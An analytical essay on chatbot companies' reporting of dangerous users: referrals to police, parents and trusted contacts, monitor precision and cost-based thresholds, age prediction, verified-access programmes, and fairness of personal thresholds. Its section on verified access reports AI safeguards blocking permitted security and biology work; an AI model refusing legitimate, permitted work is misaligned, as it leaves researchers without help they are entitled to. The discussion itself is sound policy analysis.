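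Requiring a threat to be imminent before reporting it works less well for chatbot companies than for therapists. A therapist who decides that a threat is serious but not imminent can see the patient again next week, but a company can no longer observe a user it has banned, who may carry on elsewhere. A company could let imminence determine how quickly it acts and whom it contacts, and still consider a referral when the threat is not imminent if there is strong evidence of intent, such as a named victim and an attempt to buy a gun. It could refer such a case to a police unit that specializes in assessing threats instead of calling an emergency line.

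### Choosing whom to tell

The health rule requires that the recipient be able to help. This condition is useful for chatbots because different outsiders can help with different dangers. The table suggests a starting point for each danger.

| Recipient | Trigger | Least information that serves | Is the user told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | A credible threat of serious violence against someone else | The user's identity, the threatening messages with the chatbot's replies, and any sign of an innocent explanation | Afterwards, unless this would endanger someone or harm an investigation |
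| Emergency services | A life in danger now, such as an overdose | Location, name, what has happened, and whether there is a weapon | Yes, immediately, in the chat |
| Parents of a teenager | A serious risk of self-harm, or a ban for planning violence | The kind of concern and how to help | Yes, beforehand if there is time |
| Trusted contact | A serious risk of suicide | That the subject came up and a check-in would help | Yes, beforehand |

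Police need more information than the other recipients because they have to decide whether a crime is likely. A short extract can mislead them. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objected that ChatGPT's replies were missing. Replies can show that the chatbot introduced an idea or that it and the user were writing fiction. The company should also tell police if several people may use the account.

A reviewer who has found the angry user's draft chapter about a stalker has no credible threat to report. Even without the chapter, the user has mentioned no weapon or plan in his complaint or his question about parking. If he had written that he was waiting outside the colleague's flat with a knife, the company should call the police at once and give them the flat's address. The company might also consider warning the colleague directly, as in *Tarasoff*, but it usually has only a first name or a job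 title. To identify the colleague, it would have to collect data about another person who never agreed to it.

Parents are usually well placed to help a teenager, but sometimes they are the cause of the distress. If the company tells the teenager before contacting the parents, the teenager has a chance to raise the subject with them or to say that home isn't safe. If home isn't safe, the company could direct the teenager to a child helpline instead.

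### How OpenAI's notices work

OpenAI sends parental notices only when a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. When the system detects possible signs of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parents have opted out. The notice contains only what a parent needs to support the teenager's safety, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.

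In July 2026, OpenAI extended the notices to cases in which it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. OpenAI's *家長控制簡介* (2025), the Chinese edition of its original announcement, includes this update and says the notices are not meant to cover fictional writing, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. A teenager in the angry user's place should therefore not trigger a notice, provided the reviewer can tell that the stalker is a character.

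These notices give OpenAI an option it lacked in June 2025, a step between a ban and a call to the police. But they work only if parents have linked the accounts, which a family in difficulty may be less likely to do. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI said it was still working out when to contact police or emergency services if a life was in danger and it could not reach a parent.

Adults can choose who hears about them. Under a feature that OpenAI launched in May 2026, a user with a personal account nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. The process then works as follows, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*:

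1. Automated systems detect that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the trusted contact.
3. Trained reviewers read the conversation.
4. If they agree that the situation may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that the user may have discussed suicide and encouraging the contact to check in. The message has no transcript or details of the chat.

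Notifying a trusted contact is the easiest referral to defend in terms of contextual integrity. The user chose the recipient, agreed to the condition in advance and is warned before any reviewer reads the chat. ChatGPT also suggests ways for the user to start the conversation with the contact, which could make the notice unnecessary. But someone with nobody to nominate can't benefit, and a controlling partner could insist on being the contact. OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026), which is fast for a review team but too slow for an overdose. It warns users that the feature is not an emergency service.

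A notice that leaves out the details of a chat can still expose the user's secrets. A parent who learns only that a son may be suicidal will want to know why. If the reason is that he is gay and afraid to tell his family, he may have to choose between lying and coming out that evening.

### The harm a referral can do

OpenAI has argued that "over-enforcement" can distress young people and invade their privacy, Shankar reports in *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting*. The company has an interest in saying so, but independent evidence supports the concern.

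Armed police sent to check on someone in crisis can end up killing them. The Washington Post, which began counting fatal police shootings in the United States in 2015, found that about one in five of the people killed showed signs of mental illness. The figure doesn't measure the risk of an average welfare check, because most end without violence and nobody counts them all. But it suggests that a company reporting a suicidal user should ask for an ambulance or, where one exists, a mental health team.

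Malicious people could also abuse referrals by typing threats into someone else's account to get the police sent to its owner. A reviewer who sees a sudden change in writing style or location should check whether the account was stolen before making a report.

The closest precedent for chatbot monitoring is software that scans students' messages and documents on school accounts. An Associated Press investigation by Sharon Lurye (2025) found that in Lawrence, Kansas, one such product flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework. A chatbot company looking for planned violence would probably get a higher share of false alarms, because planned violence is much rarer than the range of problems that schools look for. Schools can also check a flag by talking to the student, whom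 staff already know.

The same investigation describes how police in Tennessee arrested, strip-searched and held a 13-year-old overnight after monitoring software flagged an offensive joke about killing people. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those hospitalizations may have saved a life, but the figures don't show how many did, or how many frightened a child who only needed to talk to someone.

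The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, surveyed teachers, parents and students for its report *Hidden Harms* (2022). Among teachers whose schools used monitoring software, 44% knew of a student whom police had contacted because of it. Among LGBTQ+ students, 29% said the software had outed them or someone they knew. Several students can report the same case, so the share who were outed themselves is probably much lower. Even a low rate is serious, because parents who reject a child may throw them out of the house.

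### Do people stop talking?

People who expect a chatbot to report them may stop telling it things, including things that would have led to help. Researchers have studied this effect in several settings, but not yet with referrals by chatbot companies.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the analysis, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013. Penney compared this with traffic to other articles, which makes a general fall in Wikipedia use an unlikely explanation, but changes in the news could account for part of the drop. He also couldn't determine whether the people who stopped reading were would-be attackers or curious students, who are far more numerous.

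Students report similar caution. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 58% of high school students in monitored schools agreed that they don't share their true thoughts or ideas because of monitoring. These are self-reports, and some students may have held back in school accounts even without monitoring.

Evidence from therapy bears more directly on suicide. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent gave fear of practical consequences, most often involuntary hospitalization, as a reason. The study can't show how common such hiding is, because it included only people who had done it, but it does show why some people hide these thoughts even from a professional they have chosen to see.

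A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* predicted that the duty would increase violence by deterring patients from treatment. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared homicide rates as US states adopted different laws at different times, and estimated that laws requiring therapists to give warnings increased homicides by 5%. The estimate adjusts for lasting differences between states, but states that adopted such laws may also have changed in other ways. The data also don't show whether patients left therapy or therapists turned them away. This is only one study of one kind of law, but a company still can't assume that a stricter reporting rule will save lives overall.

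### What silence can cost

Tumbler Ridge is the obvious case against these objections. Mistaken police questioning does harm a user, but usually much less than an attack harms a child who is killed. A company that counts only false reports will underestimate the harm of staying silent, and future victims have no say in how it weighs the two harms.

A company can also fail a user by telling no one. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson PC, a law firm that is suing OpenAI, describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that no meaningful intervention followed. If that is true, Adam lost privacy to the monitoring without getting its main benefit.

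There is good evidence that reporting can stop attacks. In *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), the US Secret Service studied 67 plots against schools that were never carried out. Plotters often told others what they intended, and someone who noticed usually came forward. Most of these people knew the plotter, however, and could judge whether he was joking. A reviewer at a chatbot company may be the only person who has read the plan but is poorly placed to tell whether it is real.

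Ayer and colleagues (2023) interviewed school staff for the RAND study *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*. Some said alerts had identified students in danger whom nobody else had noticed. The researchers found little evidence on how accurate the software is or whether it reduces suicides, so the interviews justify studying the benefits properly but don't show how large they are.

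The case for telling police is stronger for violence against others than for suicide. A potential victim can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, and a trusted contact may be unable or unwilling to stop an attack. A suicidal user can often get help from people less likely to frighten them, and evidence from therapy suggests that fear of force keeps some of them from talking about suicidal thoughts. Helplines and chosen contacts therefore make sense for most suicide risks, with emergency services reserved for when a life is in immediate danger.

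### Telling users that they are monitored

A company could try to keep users from censoring themselves by saying little about its monitoring, but people would then confide in the chatbot with a false idea of how private their chats are. News of a single referral could also damage trust more than an honest notice would have. In Tran and colleagues' survey of ChatGPT users, respondents objected less to sharing when the company informed them.

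Notices about monitoring can also discourage people from speaking openly. In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed some of 255 participants a reminder that the US government monitors online activity, then asked whether they would discuss a political issue on Facebook. The reminder made participants who thought such surveillance was justified less willing to voice opinions they believed were unpopular. The study concerned government surveillance and political opinions, so the effect on someone confiding in a chatbot could be larger or smaller.

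The wording of the notice probably matters. "We may share your chats with the authorities" is so vague that a person who is merely sad may think that mentioning their sadness will bring the police. A better notice would explain that talking about suicidal feelings doesn't by itself lead to a call to anyone, that reviewers may read a chat if a life seems to be in danger, and that the company reports serious threats against other people. The notice should say this only if it matches what the company does. In a study by Blanchard and Farber, nearly half of the clients said they would have been more honest if they had been less afraid of hospitalization, so the researchers recommend that therapists explain what leads to it.

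Publishing more precise criteria reassures harmless users but can help dangerous ones avoid detection. The company can disclose the kinds of danger it reports without disclosing the phrases or score that trigger a flag. Knowing that OpenAI reports credible threats, for example, does little to help an attacker avoid detection.

A notice at sign-up is easy to forget, so users also need to be told what happens in their own case. OpenAI's trusted contact feature shows that a company can sometimes tell users before a human review. But when a company suspects violence, advance notice could lead a dangerous user to delete evidence or act sooner. US wiretap law addresses this problem by delaying notice. A judge must normally ensure that the people named in a wiretap order learn of it within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but can postpone the notice for good cause.

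A chatbot company could likewise tell users within 90 days of closing a case that a person had read their chats. The novelist would then learn about the review and could correct anything the reviewer had misunderstood. Some users would be upset by the message, especially if they had been in crisis at the time, so the company could test the wording on a small group and offer the information in the account settings instead. If the company had referred the user to police, it would first have to consider whether telling them would put anyone at risk.

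## Setting alert thresholds for everyone or for each person

If a chatbot company notified every user whose chats a reviewer had read, most of the notices would go to harmless people. The number of harmless people notified would depend on the alert threshold.

The service described earlier has one million weekly users, 100 of whom intend serious harm. If its monitor catches 90 of the 100 and has a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless users. The monitor's precision, meaning the share of flagged users who are dangerous, is then 90 / (90 + 9,999), or 0.9%. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1% and the monitor still caught 90, it would flag about 1,000 harmless users and precision would rise to 8.3%. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless users.

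In practice, a higher threshold usually also misses more of the dangerous users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same base rate as in this example. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### A billion users

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap somewhat. On a service with one billion weekly users, slightly fewer than ChatGPT has, those rates would mean 1.5 million and 700,000 people.

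The table covers only the 1.5 million. It assumes the first two monitors catch 90% of them, a reviewer needs ten minutes per case, and reviewers work 40 hours a week.

| False positive rate | Users with signs flagged | Other users flagged | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.35 million | 10 million | 12% | 47,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.35 million | 1 million | 57% | 9,800 |
| 0%, with no misses | 1.5 million | None | 100% | 6,250 |

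Precision is better than in the violence example because the base rate is 15 times as high. But even with a perfect monitor, the company would need more than 6,000 people to read chats about suicide all week. A company of this size has to let software handle most cases and send reviewers only the most serious ones. Otherwise, at a false positive rate of 1%, each week its staff would read the chats of ten million people who had shown no sign of suicidal planning.

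The 0.15% figure is uncertain because, as OpenAI warns, small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the result significantly. If its measuring tool wrongly counted one user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up a third of that figure. Many people who write about suicide never attempt it, so a monitor meant to predict attempts would have much lower precision than the table suggests.

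### Deriving the threshold from costs

A company can set its threshold by comparing the cost of a false alarm, *F*, with the cost of missing a dangerous user, *M*. Let *P* be the probability that a user is dangerous, given all the evidence. If the company doesn't flag the user, the expected cost is *P* × *M*. If it does, the expected cost is (1 − *P*) × *F*. It should therefore flag the user when:

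*P* / (1 − *P*) > *F* / *M*

The left side is the odds that the user is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before the monitor saw the evidence, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio that the risk score records. Rearranging gives the rule:

flag when likelihood ratio > (*F* / *M*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Here *p* is the person's prior risk. In the next table, a miss counts as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The signal is the one from the earlier scoring example. It multiplies the odds by 10 when it appears in a conversation and by 0.82 when it doesn't.

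| Prior risk | Likelihood ratio needed | What this means with the earlier signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 100 | Two conversations with the signal |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 | One conversation with the signal |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 | A flag on neutral evidence |
| 1 in 100 | About 0.1 | A flag until the user has had 12 conversations without the signal |

The rule treats everyone alike in one sense, because it flags them all at the same probability of danger, about 0.1%. But the amount of evidence needed to reach that probability differs greatly between users. The rule flags a user with a prior risk of 1 in 1,000 even if they have written nothing suspicious, although 999 of every 1,000 such users are harmless. This is only just worthwhile by the company's own figures, under which 999 false alarms are slightly less bad than one miss.

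The result depends heavily on the cost ratio, which is partly a moral judgement and partly a measurement. The harm attributed to a miss should include only what a flag would have prevented. If flags prevent one attack in five, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 200, and an ordinary user's messages need a likelihood ratio of about 50 instead of 10 to be flagged. The formula also treats the harm from each false alarm as independent of the others. Thousands of false alarms can overload reviewers and frighten other users into silence, so the thousandth may do more damage than the first.

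Personal thresholds can still produce better results overall. Suppose a monitor finds strong signs of danger in 40% of dangerous users and 0.1% of harmless ones, and weak signs in another 40% of dangerous users and 2% of harmless ones. It already flags users with strong signs. Suppose also that 10,000 of the million users belong to a group with a prior risk of 1 in 1,000. Flagging weak signs in this group alone would catch four more dangerous users and add 200 wrong flags, or 50 per catch. Doing the same for everyone else would add 550 wrong flags per catch. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag weak signs only in the group. The group's harmless members would be worse off, because their chance of a wrong flag would rise from 0.1% to 2.1% a week.

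A floor would prevent the most troubling result, which is flagging someone on neutral evidence. The company could send people to a reviewer only if their own recent messages reach a likelihood ratio of at least 10, whatever their prior risk. It could still act on the weak signs in the example, which have a ratio of 20, but it would miss some dangerous users whom the cost rule would have caught.

### Grounds for treating someone differently

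Whether a personal threshold is justified depends on where the estimate of prior risk comes from.

A past violation on the service is the strongest reason to lower a user's threshold, provided a reviewer has confirmed it, because the user could have avoided it. An unreviewed flag is a much weaker reason. Even at the lower false positive rate in the running example, only 8.3% of flagged users are dangerous. If the company treated 8.3% as a flagged user's new prior risk, the likelihood ratio needed for another flag would fall to about 0.01. The user, who is most likely harmless, would then need 23 conversations without the signal to get back below the threshold. If the company uses old messages to set the prior, it also has to remove them from the risk score to avoid counting them twice.

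An earlier crisis can justify more care towards a user without justifying more suspicion. Someone who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in March might benefit from a gentler answer to an ambiguous question about medicines in April. But they shared those thoughts to get help, so a violence monitor that flagged the person sooner because of them would break the transmission principle under which they spoke.

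Group membership is the hardest basis to defend for setting a person's threshold, whether the group is a nationality, a religion, people with a particular diagnosis or a cluster found by software. A harmless member did nothing to cause the higher risk estimate and can't change it. The estimate is also often poor. If a company has confirmed ten dangerous users in a group of 10,000, the group's true risk could be half the estimate or nearly twice as high, just by chance.

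A user's own request is a good reason to make a monitor more cautious. Someone who tends to become suicidal in winter could ask the company to message a trusted contact sooner than it normally would, much as gamblers can ask a casino to bar them. A company can't accept requests to relax the monitor so easily, since attackers would make them too. It should let users turn extra monitoring off after a waiting period, in case a controlling partner turned it on.

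Age and profession are the two grounds on which companies have built the most elaborate systems.

### Estimating age

OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed accounts it believes belong to minors in a separate version of the product, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. This version limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, so an adult novelist placed there by mistake might find it hard to work on a thriller.

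The published error rate is for the opposite mistake, classifying minors as adults. The Decoder and Sherwood News cite a Wall Street Journal report that the system did this about 12% of the time. With about 100 million weekly users under 18, that would leave about 12 million without the protections. The error rate predates ChatGPT for Teens, so the current rate may differ.

OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that its age prediction isn't perfect but doesn't give the share of adults misclassified as minors. That share matters because adults far outnumber minors. On a service with 900 million adults and 100 million minors, a system that correctly identified 88% of the minors and mistook 5% of the adults for minors would place 88 million minors and 45 million adults in the teen version, so about a third of the people there would be adults.

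OpenAI would rather mistake an adult for a minor than a minor for an adult. It told Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience when it could not confidently confirm a user's age. If one user in ten is a minor, (1 − *p*) / *p* is 9. Under the cost rule, users then get the teen version on neutral evidence if treating a minor as an adult is more than nine times as bad as the reverse, and an adult has to show some sign of being one to avoid it. This is much easier to justify than flagging someone for violence on neutral evidence, because the restrictions are milder and an adult can usually get them lifted.

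To lift the restrictions, the adult has to verify their age with a company called Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days of verification, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting the user's age, so it no longer infers it from their chats. Users can email OpenAI to object to its use of their data for age prediction.

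When OpenAI launched the system in January 2026, it promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But according to the help page, adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them to the teen version, while in other situations the option may not be available.

OpenAI called its age checks "a privacy compromise for adults" that was worth making, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Some adults disagreed, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that many minded the extra click less than a chatbot misreading them and then having to disclose more to correct it. Misclassified adults who refuse on principle to disclose more, or who have no acceptable ID in a country where Persona requires one, stay in the teen version.

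### Verified access for professionals

Security researchers ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a threshold shared by all users will flag them often. Verifying their profession lowers their prior risk and makes the usual signals less informative. Suppose 20% of dangerous users and 2% of harmless ones ask how to break into a server, which gives the question a likelihood ratio of 10. Among penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, perhaps 80% ask it whether they are dangerous or not. The ratio is then 1, and the monitor should ignore the question.

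Anthropic offers verified users three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in a version updated in October 2026.

| Level | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business check, and a description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team (authorized attacks on systems) | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Proof of the team's record, such as certifications or a redacted test report, plus security controls including background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
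| Specialized (critical systems, such as power grids) | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government | None |

Some limits apply at every level, including bans on extortion and on any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

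Anthropic warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked, but doesn't say how often. In an approval email that a customer posted in September, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting suspected false positives and promised to review the specific block. The form gives professionals a way to correct one wrong decision without reapplying to the whole programme.

OpenAI began a similar programme in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests, for members with the highest levels of access. Applicants for individual access show a government ID and pass identity checks that also consider signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed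 passkeys for trusted cyber access*. To make it harder for a thief to use a verified researcher's looser limits, individual members have also had to log in since September with a passkey stored on a physical device or return to standard access.

Researchers in both programmes face fewer interruptions, but they give up anonymity and often accept more monitoring. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone enrolled, except for internal use by organizations with its temporary exemption. OpenAI warns that its more permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention. This is reasonable because a provider that relaxes its real-time limits has more need to detect misuse afterwards. But a researcher who handles a client's secret vulnerabilities may not be free to accept these terms.

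In biology, access depends mainly on belonging to an institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for vetted organizations that describe themselves and their planned uses. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, has been available worldwide since September, but only to eligible organizations. Anthropic's cybersecurity approval doesn't relax its biology limits, but Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease grants that projects affected by its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

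The cost rule partly supports this difference. A biological weapon could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, so a company needs stronger evidence before it relaxes a limit. An institution can also supervise its staff and lose its access if they misuse it. But belonging to an institution is an imperfect measure of trustworthiness, because it excludes honest scientists who are between jobs and still includes dishonest ones who hold university posts.

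Verification also works poorly against some kinds of misuse because it applies to customers rather than individual requests. Ansari argues that nobody has worked out how to apply know-your-customer checks to AI use in practice. A company that trains a model on rented computers is usually a large, identifiable customer with one long job, whereas a chatbot provider receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software. Anthropic and OpenAI verify the person or organization and then have to infer whether each request fits the approved purpose. Anthropic reduces this uncertainty by limiting the number of users and requiring separate approval for work on behalf of clients.

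Novelists would have trouble qualifying for any programme like these, because there is no register of crime writers and requiring a publishing contract would exclude most beginners. For writers, it makes more sense to use responses that do little harm when the monitor is wrong.

### Matching the threshold to the response

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds to the flag, so a monitor needs a separate threshold for each response. The second column of the next table shows how many harmless people a company would accept subjecting to each response in order to apply it to one dangerous user. The figures are invented, and the last column assumes a prior risk of 1 in 10,000.

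| Response | Harmless people per dangerous user | Probability of danger needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful answer | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Human review | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Temporary pause | 20 | 5% | 500 |
| Ban | 4 | 20% | 2,500 |
| Police referral | 1 | 50% | 10,000 |

At a likelihood ratio of 1, the company could give everyone the more careful answer without trying to identify anyone. OpenAI did this when it reduced the detail ChatGPT gives all users about past mass attacks. This kind of limit needs no memory or personal threshold, so it is worth trying before a monitor that stores notes.

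Other mild responses depend on the conversation. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It later decided to send many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant so that help would come faster, and said the router redirected only the sensitive parts of a conversation. If the router misclassifies a conversation, the user may get a slightly slower or more cautious answer, but nobody has to read the chat.

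These responses stay mild only if they leave no lasting record. If each careful answer adds a point to a record that later counts towards a ban, the company is basing its most serious decisions partly on its lowest threshold. Mild responses can also become a burden when repeated. A bereaved user who gets a crisis number every time she mentions her brother's death may stop mentioning it.

More serious responses need more evidence, and human review can provide it. Suppose the monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% sends reviewers 90 dangerous users and 1,000 harmless ones a week. If the reviewers keep 90% of the dangerous cases open and close 95% of the harmless ones, 81 dangerous users and 50 harmless ones remain. This raises precision from 8.3% to 62%, which might justify a pause or even a ban with a right of appeal. Reporting all 131 users to the police would mean reporting 50 harmless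 people every week, so the company would need still more evidence before referring anyone.

Tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts suggest that a high threshold also harms people. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that parents received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gives examples from the same study. One tester posed as a 13-year-old and chatted for 15 minutes about having cut herself and wanting to cut deeper. Another wrote about making a plan "to end it" during a 30-minute conversation.

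If OpenAI's system alerted parents in half of such cases, the chance of 13 misses in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. The accounts were new, so the monitor had little history, and OpenAI's reviewers may have recognized some of the conversations as tests. The study also doesn't show how many needless alerts a lower threshold would send. Still, a 13-year-old who writes openly about wanting to cut deeper isn't a borderline case, and a parent who has linked the accounts could reasonably expect to hear about it.

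In the earlier invented figures, the angry user's complaint on Monday and question about parking on Thursday had a combined likelihood ratio of 20. With a prior risk of 1 in 10,000, the probability of danger is about 0.2%, enough for a more careful answer and a look by one reviewer, who would find the draft chapter. If a reviewer had previously confirmed that the user threatened someone, and this raised the prior risk to 1 in 100, the probability would be about 17%. The company could then pause the account while a reviewer read the chapter, but it would not have enough evidence for a ban.

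## Checking whether personal thresholds are fair

If a monitor uses personal thresholds, two people could write the same messages about a former colleague and a parked car and be treated differently. A reviewer might glance at one account and pause the other because its owner had once threatened someone. The company needs a definition of fairness to judge whether such a difference is fair.

### Four standards that conflict

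People who disagree about whether a risk score is fair usually have different standards in mind:

- One threshold: the monitor needs the same amount of evidence to flag anyone.
- Equal false positive rates: harmless people run the same risk of a wrong flag in every group.
- Equal miss rates: the monitor overlooks the same share of dangerous users in every group.
- Equal precision: a flag is as likely to be right in one group as in another.

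Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score with equal precision can't also have equal false positive rates and equal miss rates if the groups have different base rates. The proof uses one identity, in which *p* is a group's base rate:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

In a group of *N* users, *pN* are dangerous, and the monitor flags *pN* × (1 − miss rate) of them. For each correct flag, there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of harmless users, (1 − *p*)*N*.

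Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.1% and 0.02%, and precision is 10% and the miss rate 20% in both. The false positive rates are then 0.72% and 0.14%, so a harmless person is five times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The table shows what happens in groups of 100,000 when the company equalizes two measures at a time.

| What is equal | Group with 100 dangerous users | Group with 20 dangerous users | What differs |
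|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 80 caught, 720 wrong flags | 16 caught, 144 wrong flags | False positive rate: 0.72% and 0.14% |
| False positive rate and miss rate | 80 caught, 720 wrong flags | 16 caught, 720 wrong flags | Precision: 10% and 2.2% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 16 caught, 144 wrong flags | 16 caught, 144 wrong flags | Miss rate: 84% and 20% |

If the monitor's signals work equally well in both groups, one threshold for everyone gives the results in the second row. The company can't get the first row's results just by raising the threshold for the lower-risk group, because a threshold high enough to cut the wrong flags to 144 would probably also miss some of the 16 dangerous users.

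Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that black and white defendants with a high-risk label were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, a label with the property Northpointe described had to produce some imbalance in the errors.

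The best standard depends on what a flag does to people. Chouldechova shows that when a high score brings a fixed extra penalty, the average penalty for harmless people differs between two groups by that extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If each flag pauses an account for a week, harmless members of the higher-risk group above would lose about an hour more access per week on average, though in practice a few of them would lose the whole week. For pauses, bans and referrals, a company should therefore look first at false positive rates. When a flag brings an offer of help, the miss rate matters more, because the people the monitor misses aren't offered help.

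A wrong referral can be more dangerous for someone from a marginalized community, even if everyone is equally likely to get one. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of chatbots and mental health support, cites reports of families who called for mental health help and got police instead, with particular harm to marginalized communities.

### The case for personal thresholds, and against them

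Defenders of personal thresholds argue that a company using a single threshold ignores relevant evidence. In the previous section's invented example, lowering the threshold for a higher-risk group produced 50 wrong flags per additional catch, compared with 550 for everyone else. A company that refuses to use this information will miss more attacks or flag more harmless people.

Personal thresholds can also protect vulnerable people. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave GPT-3.5 Turbo information about the psychological traits of the person reading a message. The model's F1 score for judging harm to that person rose by 1.5% to 4.4%, and it found more harmful messages for vulnerable readers. But when a message and the reader's traits pointed in opposite directions, this information reversed the model's verdict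 in up to 9% of cases. Kath and colleagues warn that such systems could apply the same rule unfairly to different people.

Critics object that a personal threshold can penalize harmless people for what others in their group have done. It can also penalize people for being ill, or for having been honest about their illness, which gives them a reason to say less next time.

A group average may help a company decide where to offer support, but it is a poor reason to suspect someone. Defenders of using group averages can correctly answer that all evidence about danger is statistical, since even a threatening message counts against its author only because of what other people who wrote such messages went on to do. Unlike an ethnicity, though, a message is something the user can explain afterwards.

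### A single threshold can also fail a group

Using the same threshold for everyone doesn't guarantee fairness either. Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide*, tested two models on health records from nearly 14 million mental health visits in seven US health systems. When one model flagged the 10% of visits with the highest predicted risk, it caught 62.2% of the visits by White patients that were followed by suicide within 90 days, but only 10.0% of such visits by Black patients.

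The estimate for Black patients is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 23%, because only 65 of their visits in the whole dataset preceded a suicide. Their suicide rate per visit was also about a fifth of the rate for White patients, so an accurate score would put fewer of their visits above the threshold. But the model was also poor at ranking Black patients by risk. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. Lowering the threshold for these groups would catch more people but also add many wrong flags, because the model ranks patients in these groups so poorly.

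Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) gives several possible causes of this inequity. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients face barriers to mental health care, so their records contain fewer warning signs. Clinicians are less likely to diagnose them, and officials may record some of their suicides as accidents. A chatbot monitor could have a similar problem with people who rarely write about their feelings or write about them in ways its developers didn't expect.

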